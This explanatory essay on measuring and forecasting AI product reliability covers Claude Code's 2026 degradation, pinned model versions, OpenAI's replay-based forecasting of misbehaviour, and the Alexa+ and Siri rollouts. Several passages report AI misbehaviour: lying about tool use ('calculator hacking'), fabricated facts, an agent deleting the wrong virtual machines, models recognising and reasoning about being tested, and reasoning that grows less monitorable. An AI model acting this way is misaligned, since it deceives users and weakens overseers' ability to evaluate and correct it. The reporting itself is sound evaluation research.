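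- On 26 March, it began deleting Claude's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The program should have done this once, when the user came back, but a bug made it repeat the deletion at every turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until engineers fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and usually no more than 100 in a final reply. Weeks of testing had found no harm, but one test in a broader set then showed a 3% drop. The company removed the instruction on 20 April.

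Lost reasoning had also lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic did not catch the bug in code reviews, automated tests or employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments had made it harder to reproduce.

Server faults caused the 2025 problems, but in 2026 the servers were working properly, and customers who sent requests directly to the same models saw no change. Two of the three changes in 2026 did what the engineers intended, but the engineers misjudged how badly they would affect users. The tests on live servers that Anthropic promised in 2025 could have revealed these problems only if they ran through the public version of Claude Code. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use that exact version, and says it will run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's instructions.

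Anthropic's explanation may be incomplete. Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, analysed more than 6,800 of her company's coding sessions and dated the decline to about February, before any of the three changes. She linked it to a new setting that hid the model's reasoning from users, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*. Anthropic replied that the setting affected only the display. One of Laurenzo's measures fits Anthropic's dates better, since cases where Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for needless permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day afterwards.

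LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) complains that users waited seven weeks for an explanation while assuming they were causing the problem themselves. Anthropic had announced the lower reasoning setting in a message inside the program, and users could turn it back up, though most kept the default. Users could not have adjusted a setting to avoid the bug that deleted reasoning, because nobody knew about it.

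### What a pinned version fixes

A test result for a product can therefore be relied on only while the model, harness and servers that produced it stay the same. A business that builds on Claude can keep one of these constant, the model, by naming the exact version it wants. Engineers call this pinning.

Many products also offer an alias, a name that the company can move from one version to the next. In Anthropic's 2025 documentation, for example, the alias `claude-3-7-sonnet-latest` always led to the newest version, while the dated name `claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219` always led to the same one. The documentation recommended the dated name for finished products. Since the 4.6 generation, Claude's names have had no date, but each still refers to one fixed version, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*.

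Pinning a model fixes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anthropic says the request router, safety filters and sampling software can still change, and that such a change is the most likely cause if a pinned model starts behaving differently. The faults of August 2025 were in the routing and in the software that generates text, so pinning Sonnet 4 wouldn't have protected anyone. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* stated in 2025 that versions with the same date were "identical across all platforms". That may have been true of the weights, but for a few weeks Sonnet 4 worked better through Google.

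Changes to safety filters can make an accurate description of a model's behavior outdated within days. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has filters that pass risky requests to a weaker model. When a journalist asked it "What is protein?", the filters sent the question to the weaker model. By the time he published Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that same week, the question got a normal answer.

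Outside researchers have also found that a model's behavior can change while its pinned name stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured several components of a bias in a Claude 4.6 model and later measured them again. One had halved while a related one was exactly the same, so a single overall score might have hidden the change. The paper concludes that pinning a model's weights does not pin its behavior.

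A model's results can change even when the company has changed nothing. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that database code written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and takes this as a sign of silent changes to the servers. But sampling could easily explain a single failure. Chen, Zaharia and Zou accounted for this when they compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also asked the same version the same questions again, and its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Only differences larger than this are evidence of a change.

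A business can therefore keep a set of its own typical requests, measure how much the results vary on an ordinary day, and rerun the set every week. Pinning a model version still helps, because it rules out a version change as the cause when the results change. But Anthropic eventually retires every version, and Alexa+ customers cannot pin one at all.

### Did Anthropic weaken Claude on purpose?

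Many users suspected that Anthropic had secretly made Claude worse to save money. In 2023, users had similarly accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", which the company denied, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. The suspicion is reasonable because running a large model is expensive and customers can't see which model is answering.

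In its 2025 report, Anthropic denies ever reducing quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". The details mostly support this. Stray Thai words save no money, and a company trying to cut costs would be unlikely to send short requests to servers meant for very long ones. The report also includes code that reproduces the ranking fault, and Anthropic shared this code with the engineers who developed the method. Outsiders can't check what share of requests each fault affected, or whether Anthropic left out other causes.

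The denial also doesn't rule out lowering quality for other reasons, and in March 2026 Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly worse answers to gain speed. In April 2026 the company said more broadly that "we never intentionally degrade our models". Less than seven weeks later it released Fable 5 and disclosed in the 319-page system card that the product would deliberately give weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced AI, without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

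After an outcry, the company apologised and made the limits visible within about a day. According to a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it had hidden them because users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a visible one takes longer to build. The policy had nothing to do with saving money, and Anthropic disclosed it itself. Users can't assume that no company would hide a limit, but this episode isn't evidence that the faults of 2025 were deliberate.

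Outsiders could test the cost-saving theory by sending the same questions at busy and quiet hours for several weeks. If Anthropic weakened Claude under load, scores would fall at busy times. The test would need to be large, because with 50 tasks a day and a model that solves half of them, luck alone can move the daily score by 14 points either way. The 2025 report prompted an independent project to test Claude Code every day, according to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. Another daily test, *GardenBench* (2026), recorded a slight dip in GPT-5.6 Sol's scores two days before OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after release. The timing suggests a link, but one small dip could be chance.

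Researchers have also tried to identify the model behind a service from its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found this difficult when the substitute is a compressed copy of the real model. These methods can also wrongly flag a service as using a substitute. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing methods on a service that ran the right model in nine legitimate configurations. Every method wrongly flagged the service in at least one configuration, and three did so every time reasoning was switched off. The paper's own method, which compares a service with all the permitted configurations, produced far fewer false flags.

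For a model like Claude, whose weights are secret, Lu and colleagues take their reference answers from the developer's own service. Their method can therefore detect a reseller that substitutes a cheaper model, but it can't show that the developer's service was working properly when they collected those answers. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose checking a small share of requests with cryptographic proofs of the computation, which they say slows the service by less than 1%. The developer would have to agree to produce the proofs. In August 2025, Anthropic would have passed a check that confirmed only which model was running, because it was running the right model even though some of the answers were in the wrong alphabet.

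## OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations before release

User complaints, rather than tests, alerted OpenAI to ChatGPT's flattery and Anthropic to Claude's decline. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to detect some faults earlier. The company takes real conversations with an older model, has the new model write the next reply, and counts how often the new model misbehaves.

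*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's experiments with GPT-5-series models. These experiments are probably the best published evidence that a developer can forecast some of a chatbot's behaviour, although the forecasts are less accurate than OpenAI's headline figures suggest.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

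Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. The method has five steps:

1. Software picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with GPT-5.2. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes GPT-5.2's reply and everything after it.
2. GPT-5.4 writes a new reply to each message, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
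4. For each known kind of misbehaviour, a language model acting as a grader reads every new reply and decides whether it is an example. The share of replies that are examples is the forecast.
5. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on GPT-5.4's real conversations and compare the two rates.

If the graders find harassment in 20 of 200,000 new replies, the forecast is 10 in 100,000.

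The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed names and account details. The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, business customers, outside developers' products, and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts apply only to the rest of ChatGPT's traffic.

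OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine concern dishonesty, such as when the model claims to have finished work it hasn't done.

### An error of a factor of 1.5

OpenAI reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour forecast at 10 in 100,000, an error of that size means that the real rate is either 15 or about 6.7. Half the errors were larger than this. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 range from almost perfect to very poor, as these examples from the appendix by Williams and colleagues show:

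| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled between the two models, and OpenAI could have known this from the forecast before any customer used GPT-5.4.

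A developer can also forecast without a simulation, by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the median error of this guess, calculated from the published rates, is also about 1.5. The guess comes within a factor of two of the real rate for 13 of the 20 behaviours, compared with 15 for the simulation. The simulation did not beat the guess on a stricter statistical score, although the researchers had predicted it would.

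Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a prediction of "no change" is hard to beat. For eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer to the actual rate than that prediction did. These larger changes matter most to a developer, who wants a warning when something is about to get worse.

### Which way a rate will move

Predicting whether a behaviour will become more or less common is easier than predicting its rate, because some errors cancel out when two simulated rates are compared. For example, the simulated rate for harassment was 33% too low for GPT-5.2 and 42% too low for GPT-5.4. A developer who compared GPT-5.4's simulated rate of 36.5 with GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would have expected a large fall. A developer who compared the two simulated rates, 36.5 and 37.6, would have correctly expected little change.

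OpenAI says the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for its usual test, a set of real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. In its report on GPT-5.4, OpenAI warns that error rates on these hard prompts don't represent average traffic. The rates on hard prompts and in real conversations can move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on hard prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real conversations fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

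The simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the hard prompts were right in 7 (54%). The cases cover three releases and include only harmful content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model had passed every prompt, so the prompts couldn't show whether the rate would rise or fall. The simulation's lead is much smaller without extremism, where it gets 9 out of 10 right and the hard prompts get 7. It is also much smaller if small changes count too, with 20 out of 27 against 16.

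Before a release, a developer also doesn't know which behaviours will change a lot, so she can't restrict her attention to those. She sees only the simulated change and has to decide whether to believe it. In 12 of the 27 cases, the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 10 of those 12 the real rate changed in the same direction. The sample is small, but a warning that is right five times in six would be valuable.

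The timing of the forecasts also matters, because it is easy to predict something that has already happened. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers ran the simulation after the models were out. For GPT-5.4, they registered their predictions publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, when people had been using the model for weeks, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. They later corrected two mistakes in their figures, both of which had made their method look better. The published forecasts for GPT-5.4 are therefore genuine predictions, but OpenAI didn't have them in this form when it decided to release the model.

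### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again. The model and the messages were the same, so any difference between the simulated and real rates had to come from chance or the conditions of the simulation. These conditions caused most of the largest errors. If they had matched the real product, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

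The researchers mainly blame the software that generated the replies, which differed from ChatGPT's own, and say they have since fixed this. But in its report on GPT-5.6, published later in 2026, OpenAI says the simulation had changed too much for it to fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5. When it simulated GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, the median error was still 1.5.

The method can also miss a fault that exists only in the live product. If Anthropic had replayed conversations on separate, correctly configured servers in August 2025, it would have found nothing wrong with Claude.

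### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI's researchers call calculator hacking. The model used its web browser to do a sum while behaving as though it had searched for information. The answer might be right, but a user who thought it came from a website would trust it for the wrong reason.

In its summary, OpenAI says the simulation "was able to surface calculator hacking before release". Williams and colleagues say more carefully in the paper that the audit *would have* found it, since they audited the simulated release after GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025. They call the result limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour. It is still encouraging that ordinary requests from old conversations brought out the behaviour in the new model. The older model didn't do it, so none of those conversations contained it.

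The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was about calculator hacking. The simulation suggested that it would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common as before. OpenAI then found no calculator hacking when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good news if the repairs to the simulation worked, but the same method had already underestimated this behaviour once.

### Tests that look like tests

A model may behave better when its context suggests that someone is testing it. Suppose a model lies in 100 of every 100,000 ordinary replies, but in only 10 when the request looks like a test. A developer whose tests are all easy to recognise will forecast 10 lies per 100,000 replies, a tenth of the real rate, however many tests she runs.

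Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests are. They showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test:

| Source of the record | Share GPT-5.2 classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% |
| Six groups of conventional tests | 98.9% to 100% |

The model seems to have relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or wanting help with schoolwork.

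A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it. Recognising a test probably doesn't matter on a mathematics exam, where the model is supposed to do its best anyway, but it matters more in tests of honesty. The researchers therefore also searched the model's private reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or monitored, which they call metagaming. They found such signs in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, but in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for cheating. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), by researchers from OpenAI and the testing company Apollo Research, says that such awareness has already influenced the results of some tests.

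GPT-5.2 classified replayed and real conversations as tests about equally often. This finding is slightly weaker than the claim in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* that a model in a replayed conversation doesn't realise it is in a test. A later model may be better at spotting small differences between replayed and real conversations. A reader commenting on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* asked what makes a model suspicious during a replay. One reply mentioned tools that return errors and files that have changed unexpectedly, and added that this seems to happen in real use too.

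The problem has become more urgent since the study. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning refers much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's to being tested, and that Apollo Research thought this severely limited what its own tests of Astra could show.

### How many trials a rare failure takes

A replay can only find what happens in the replies it generates. If a model misbehaves at a rate *p*, the chance that the misbehaviour doesn't occur in *n* independent replies is

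(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*).

This falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. A developer who wants a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once therefore needs about 3/*p* replies:

| Rate of failure | Replies needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

If a developer tests *n* replies and sees no failures, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A thousand successes in a row are therefore compatible with a failure rate of nearly 1 in 333, which would mean about 3,000 failures a day at a million requests a day.

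OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. With about 200,000 replayed conversations, a behaviour at exactly that rate has a 63% chance of appearing. Seeing it once would show that it exists but give only a very rough idea of how common it is. The forecast for extremism in GPT-5.4 was 1.3 in 100,000, or two or three replies in a sample of that size, and the real rate was 4.6 in 100,000.

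After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers also searched about 700,000 real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that they would notice anything that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would occur about 20 times, with only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. If the assumption is right, they can be fairly confident that GPT-5.4 has no new misbehaviour more common than that. But on a service with 100 million messages a day, a failure just below this limit would occur nearly 3,000 times a day.

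Random sampling is unlikely to catch failures much rarer than this. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for this in the estimate. If a failure occurs only in the 1% of conversations that mention medication, a developer who replays only those needs a hundredth as many replies. But she has to guess correctly where the failure is, which random sampling was supposed to make unnecessary.

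### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

Counting failures treats all safe replies alike, although some came much closer to going wrong than others. Because replies are sampled, a prompt that gets a refusal once may get dangerous instructions on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to predict failures that haven't occurred in any test.

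For each prompt, the researchers, most of them at Anthropic, measured the probability that the model would give a particular harmful answer. They could often calculate this from the model's probabilities for each piece of text, without waiting for the answer to come up. They then looked at how the highest probability in a collection rises as the collection grows. In this invented example, *p* is the probability for the most dangerous prompt that a developer would expect to find:

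| Number of prompts | ln(1/*p*) | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, ln(1/*p*) halves. Jones and colleagues found that real models often follow a similar pattern, though the factor isn't always a half. A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts can estimate the factor from the ten most dangerous ones and fill in the remaining rows. In the example, none of the prompts she tested was likely to cause a failure on a single attempt, but she can predict that at least one in a set of 100,000 will cause a failure more than a third of the time.

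To check such forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all experiments of this type. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. A simpler statistical method had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the probability, which is the more dangerous mistake, in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method.

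A forecast accurate only to within a factor of ten is poor for a customer but can be useful to a developer, who mainly needs to know whether a failure will occur once a year or every hour. The models tested are old now, and the longest extrapolation covered a thousandfold increase in prompts, far less than the jump from a few thousand tests to billions of real requests. Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts will resemble the tested ones. That assumption is weakest for the highest-stakes requests, because people seeking dangerous instructions will change their approach when one fails.

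### New users, new products and simulated tools

OpenAI's method similarly assumes that people will keep saying the kinds of things they said to the old model. A better model may change what they say. After Amazon introduced Alexa+, complex searches became much more common on Fire TV, and a replay of the earlier searches would have contained very few of them.

To test how much the age of the messages matters, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's replies to messages from GPT-5.2's conversations with its replies to messages from its own. Age caused smaller errors than the conditions of the simulation did. However, ChatGPT didn't change drastically between those two models, and the researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after a major new feature. They also found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more while one model was in use than it changed from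 that model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain part of this variation. The researchers now think replaying only the most recent conversations would have been better.

A replay also stops after one reply, so in an hour-long conversation, an older model wrote all the earlier replies. Suppose that model disagreed with a user's false claim twenty times. With those replies in its context, the new model will probably disagree again, although on its own it might have given in after five messages. Continuing the conversation would require a simulated user, with the faults that the Oxford trial exposed. The researchers report that simulating several turns in preliminary experiments didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

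The first version of a product has no past conversations to replay, and outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's because they are private. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's conversations to 2.44 with WildChat. The replays correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is useful to an auditor with no other evidence, but WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it should suit a new chatbot much better than a language model in a new kitchen appliance.

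Replaying conversations is also harder when the product can take actions. If a user asked for old files to be deleted, the developer can't let an unreleased model delete them during the replay, and the files may already be gone. OpenAI therefore has another language model simulate the tools' responses. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding assistant. They showed a real session and a simulated one to a third language model, the judge, and asked which was real. At first, the judge picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some live services. With these additions, the judge picked the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected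 from guessing. In a later test with GPT-5.6 Sol, the figure was 42%.

Simulated coding sessions suggested that Sol would be more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions a user would strongly object to. OpenAI says it saw increases of similar size when its staff began to use the model. In one case, a user told Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them, so it deleted data on three others. The forecast was easier to make because part of the replayed work came from sessions with a nearly finished version of Sol.

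A home would be harder to simulate than a folder of code, because programmers keep exact records of how their code looked on a given day and nobody keeps such records of a kitchen. A tool simulator has no record of the coffee machine's water tank, so it can easily report that the machine has started when the tank is empty.

### When the grader is wrong

The method also relies on graders to recognise misbehaviour, and even an excellent grader can overestimate how common a rare behaviour is. Suppose a model lies in 10 of every 100,000 replies. A grader that catches every lie but wrongly flags one honest reply in 10,000 is right 99.99% of the time. It will still flag about 20 of the 100,000 replies as lies, and about half of those will be false alarms.

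Comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release doesn't reveal this, because the same grader produces both figures. Both may be 20 in 100,000 and wrong by a factor of two. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader for fabricated facts is relatively prone to false alarms. In the report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced one apparently bad score to requests to translate text that contained forbidden content. Its rules allow such translations, but someone had to read the replies to find out that they explained the score.

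For dishonesty, the graders also read the model's private reasoning. A reply that presents a guess as a fact looks the same as a sincere mistake unless the reasoning shows that the model treated it as a guess. This check works only while models write down what influences their answers. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says Astra's reasoning is less useful for this kind of monitoring than Sol's. Tomek Korbak, who helped develop the replay method, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend, according to Transformer. If it continues, forecasts may show less dishonesty each year because the graders are missing more of it.

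### From a rate to one person

Even a perfect forecast would be an average over everyone whose conversations OpenAI had sampled. GPT-5.4 reinforced delusional or similar beliefs in about 5 of every 100,000 replies. Suppose one message in 1,000 comes from someone with such beliefs, and the model reinforces them in 5% of its replies to those people. That would produce the same average, but the risk would be 1 in 20 per message for those people and zero for everyone else.

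OpenAI could calculate separate rates for different kinds of conversation, as long as each kind had enough examples. A developer could even replay a single customer's history, with her permission. So far OpenAI has published forecasts only of misbehaviour, but it says the method could apply to anything a model does, including whether it carries out a request correctly. If the buyer with the coffee machine had made 300 coffee requests and the new version sent the correct command for all of them, she could expect fewer than 1 in 100 similar requests to fail at that step. That rate would be far more relevant to her than an average over millions of strangers. But collecting the requests would take about a year, and the simulated coffee machine would have to fail to start whenever the real one had been in her husband's account.

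## Postponing Siri and releasing Alexa+ to volunteers

OpenAI can replay old conversations because people have been talking to ChatGPT for years. When Amazon and Apple set out to rebuild their voice assistants, they had plenty of short commands on record, but those didn't show what people would say to an assistant that could hold a conversation. Amazon gave its unfinished product to customers who asked for it, while Apple advertised its new Siri and then postponed it.

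| | Alexa+ | The new Siri |
|---|---|---|
| First shown | September 2023 | June 2024 |
| First general or limited release | End of March 2025, to a small number of customers | September 2026, as an optional test version |
| Time between | 18 months | 27 months |

### Amazon's demonstration and the delay

In September 2023 David Limp, then head of Amazon's devices business, showed reporters an Alexa that could chat about his favourite football team. Amazon said American customers would soon get a free preview. Amazon was aiming internally for a test version in early 2024, according to Fortune, but missed that date by about a year.

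For *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI*, Goldman (2024) interviewed more than a dozen former employees about the delay. One said that the new Alexa "didn't meet the go/no-go criteria", Amazon's conditions for release. Another said it was very hard to "test all aspects of that black box". The team also lacked examples of people talking naturally to Alexa, because customers had learned to speak in commands. The team used software to invent training dialogues, but one scientist said "there's a gazillion ways people can say the same thing".

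Amazon told Goldman that these accounts were dated, and it disputed several of them. But Rohit Prasad, who led its AI work, agreed that the product wasn't ready. Futurism reports that in January 2025 he told the Financial Times there were still "several technical hurdles" and that hallucinations had to come close to zero.

He set such a strict standard because people use Alexa so often. A former senior member of the Alexa team warned that even a small percentage of wrong answers could mean thousands of mistakes a day, according to The Decoder. The real number would probably be higher. Amazon told Goldman that customers use Alexa tens of millions of times an hour. At 20 million uses an hour, one error in 10,000 would produce 48,000 mistakes a day.

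Amazon unveiled Alexa+ the month after Prasad's remark. When the reporter for Engadget's *Amazon's generative AI vision for Alexa is appealing, but unproven* asked about hallucinations, Rausch said that the assistant doesn't rely on language models alone and that "every piece of software makes mistakes". The company had probably decided that a small group of customers could put up with more mistakes than all its customers could, though its engineers may have made great progress in those few weeks.

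The group grew more slowly than Amazon had hoped. According to GeekWire, the first few customers got Alexa+ around 31 March 2025, and Amazon aimed to reach millions in May. The Verge's *More than a million people now have Alexa Plus* puts the number at hundreds of thousands in May and just over a million in June. Panos Panay, who had replaced Limp, expected to release it to everyone in 2025, but the general release in the United States came in February 2026. By July, Canada had it too, and customers in eight other countries could get early access, according to Amazon's updated launch announcement.

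### Apple's 80 percent

In June 2024, Apple presented a version of Siri that would draw on a user's messages and emails and carry out tasks inside her apps. Apple featured it in celebrity advertisements for its most expensive iPhones, as Pixel Envy's *Apple Confirms Delayed Launch of Personalized Siri Features* points out. On 7 March 2025, Apple announced in a statement to Axios that "it's going to take us longer than we thought". Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025) noted that the features hadn't appeared even in the test software that Apple gives to developers.

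A week later, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman reported on a leaked meeting at Apple. According to the passage Willison (2025) quotes, the executive in charge of Siri had told his staff that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. This second-hand account leaves out which requests Apple tried and what counted as working.

Apple's executives later confirmed the general point on the record but gave no figure. Craig Federighi, the head of software, told the company's 2025 conference that the work "needed more time to reach our high-quality bar", according to Fortune (2025). In an interview reported by techyes, he said that Apple had working early versions but that they weren't reliable enough "to be an Apple product". His colleague Greg Joswiak said the error rate was unacceptable.

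If the leaked figures are right and the failures are spread evenly, someone who makes five such requests a day would see all five succeed on about one day in three at an 80% success rate, and about one day in eight at a two-thirds success rate.

Apple didn't need real customers to find out that Siri wasn't ready. If an assistant fails 20 of 100 requests in the laboratory, testing it on more requests won't show that it is reliable. It is much harder for a company to show from its own tests that an assistant is ready, because ruling out fairly rare failures takes thousands of successes in a row, on requests, phones and apps like those of real customers.

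Apple waited another 18 months. Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, said that Apple had a first version working that year, which added tool calls to the old Siri, according to 9to5Mac. TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* reports that this version fell short of what the company wanted, so the engineers started from scratch. Apple's executives had mostly talked about errors in 2025, while Rockwell mostly talked about ambition. Both explanations may be true, in which case some of the delay went into building a better assistant than the one Apple had advertised.

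Apple's *WWDC26* (2026) announced the result, Siri AI, on 8 June 2026. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reports that Apple used Google's Gemini models to train it.

Apple's release looked much like Amazon's. Mint's *Apple rolls out iOS 27 with redesigned Siri AI* describes Siri AI as a beta, or test version, that users have to switch on themselves and may have to join a waitlist for. It worked only in English at first. Apple added more languages on 26 October, but Siri AI was still a beta and unavailable to iPhone owners in the European Union, according to the German site ifun's *Siri AI*.

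People who join Apple's waitlist are volunteers, as with Alexa+, but Apple may be using the list to limit the load on its servers as much as to protect its customers. Apple also limits daily use of some features, and International Business Times' *Apple Releases iOS 27 With Long-Awaited Siri AI Overhaul* reports that these limits depend partly on demand.

### What a company learns from volunteers

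Volunteers give Alexa+ real requests to replace the ones Amazon's engineers had been inventing. They also use it with combinations of devices, routines and subscriptions that the engineers would be unlikely to try in a laboratory.

The number of volunteers determines which faults are likely to show up. A group of 300 randomly chosen homes will usually include a fault that affects one home in 100, but a group would need about 30,000 homes to be as likely to include one that affects one in 10,000. By starting small, a company can catch common faults while they affect only a few people, then find rarer ones as it adds more homes.

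In TechRadar's *'It's astonishing to watch the usage patterns' on Alexa+*, Panay gave another reason for going slowly. He said that a company with a brand-new AI product starts from zero, whereas Amazon was changing something that hundreds of millions of people already used, some of them for ten years. If the new Alexa couldn't set a timer, those people would lose a feature they already had.

### Who volunteers, and what they stop asking for

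Amazon gave priority to owners of four Echo Show models, according to Digital Trends, so the first homes weren't chosen at random. All four models have screens, which make it easier to notice when the assistant has misheard, and Panay thinks Alexa+ is better with one.

People who ask for an unfinished product probably also use it differently from later customers. Suppose Alexa+ gets 95% of simple requests right and 70% of complicated ones. If half of the volunteers' requests are complicated, their success rate is 82.5%. If only one in ten of later customers' requests is complicated, their rate is 92.5%. Early access would then make the product look worse than most customers will find it. But volunteers may also be better at rewording a request or fixing a setting, which would make it look better. The company can't tell which effect is larger until it has other customers to compare the volunteers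 with.

Customers also change their behaviour when something fails. Suppose 1,000 people ask Alexa+ for coffee every morning, and it never works for 100 of them. On the first day, 10% of coffee requests fail. After a week, those 100 people have given up and gone back to pressing the button on the coffee machine, so the failure rate falls to zero even though Amazon hasn't fixed anything.

The same happens on a larger scale when dissatisfied customers return to the old Alexa, as mobiFlip's reviewer did, because their requests disappear from the figures for Alexa+. Amazon could correct for this by counting the customers who tried something once or twice and never again, or by asking people why they left. It may well do both, but it hasn't published the results.

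### More use and corner cases

When TechRadar's interviewer told Panay that Alexa+ was "clearly not fully baked", he replied that there were "a few corner cases where the kinks are being worked out" but that "ultimately, you see the engagement". Rausch similarly said in The Star's *Alexa got an AI brain transplant. How smart is it now?* (2025) that "we've got some edges to sand" and that Amazon would soon fix many of the flaws.

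Amazon's best figure comes from Rausch, who told the Association for Advancing Automation that the same users listened to 25% more music after they moved from Alexa to Alexa+. Because the people are the same, the rise can't come from music lovers volunteering first. The rise is also some evidence that music requests usually work, since people would presumably listen less if they kept getting the wrong songs.

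But the rise in use is weak evidence about how well Alexa+ handles any particular request. Rausch attributes the rise to things like artist trivia and instant playlists, which can keep people listening even if the assistant is bad at finding a song by name. The wrong songs that Pogue heard might also have counted as listening. Some use also comes from people trying out the new product. TechRadar's *Enough chit-chat* reports that much of what users say to Alexa+ is questions about what it can now do. Each of these questions adds to the count of conversations. OpenAI had already learned from the update that made its model flatter users that people may use a product more after it gets worse.

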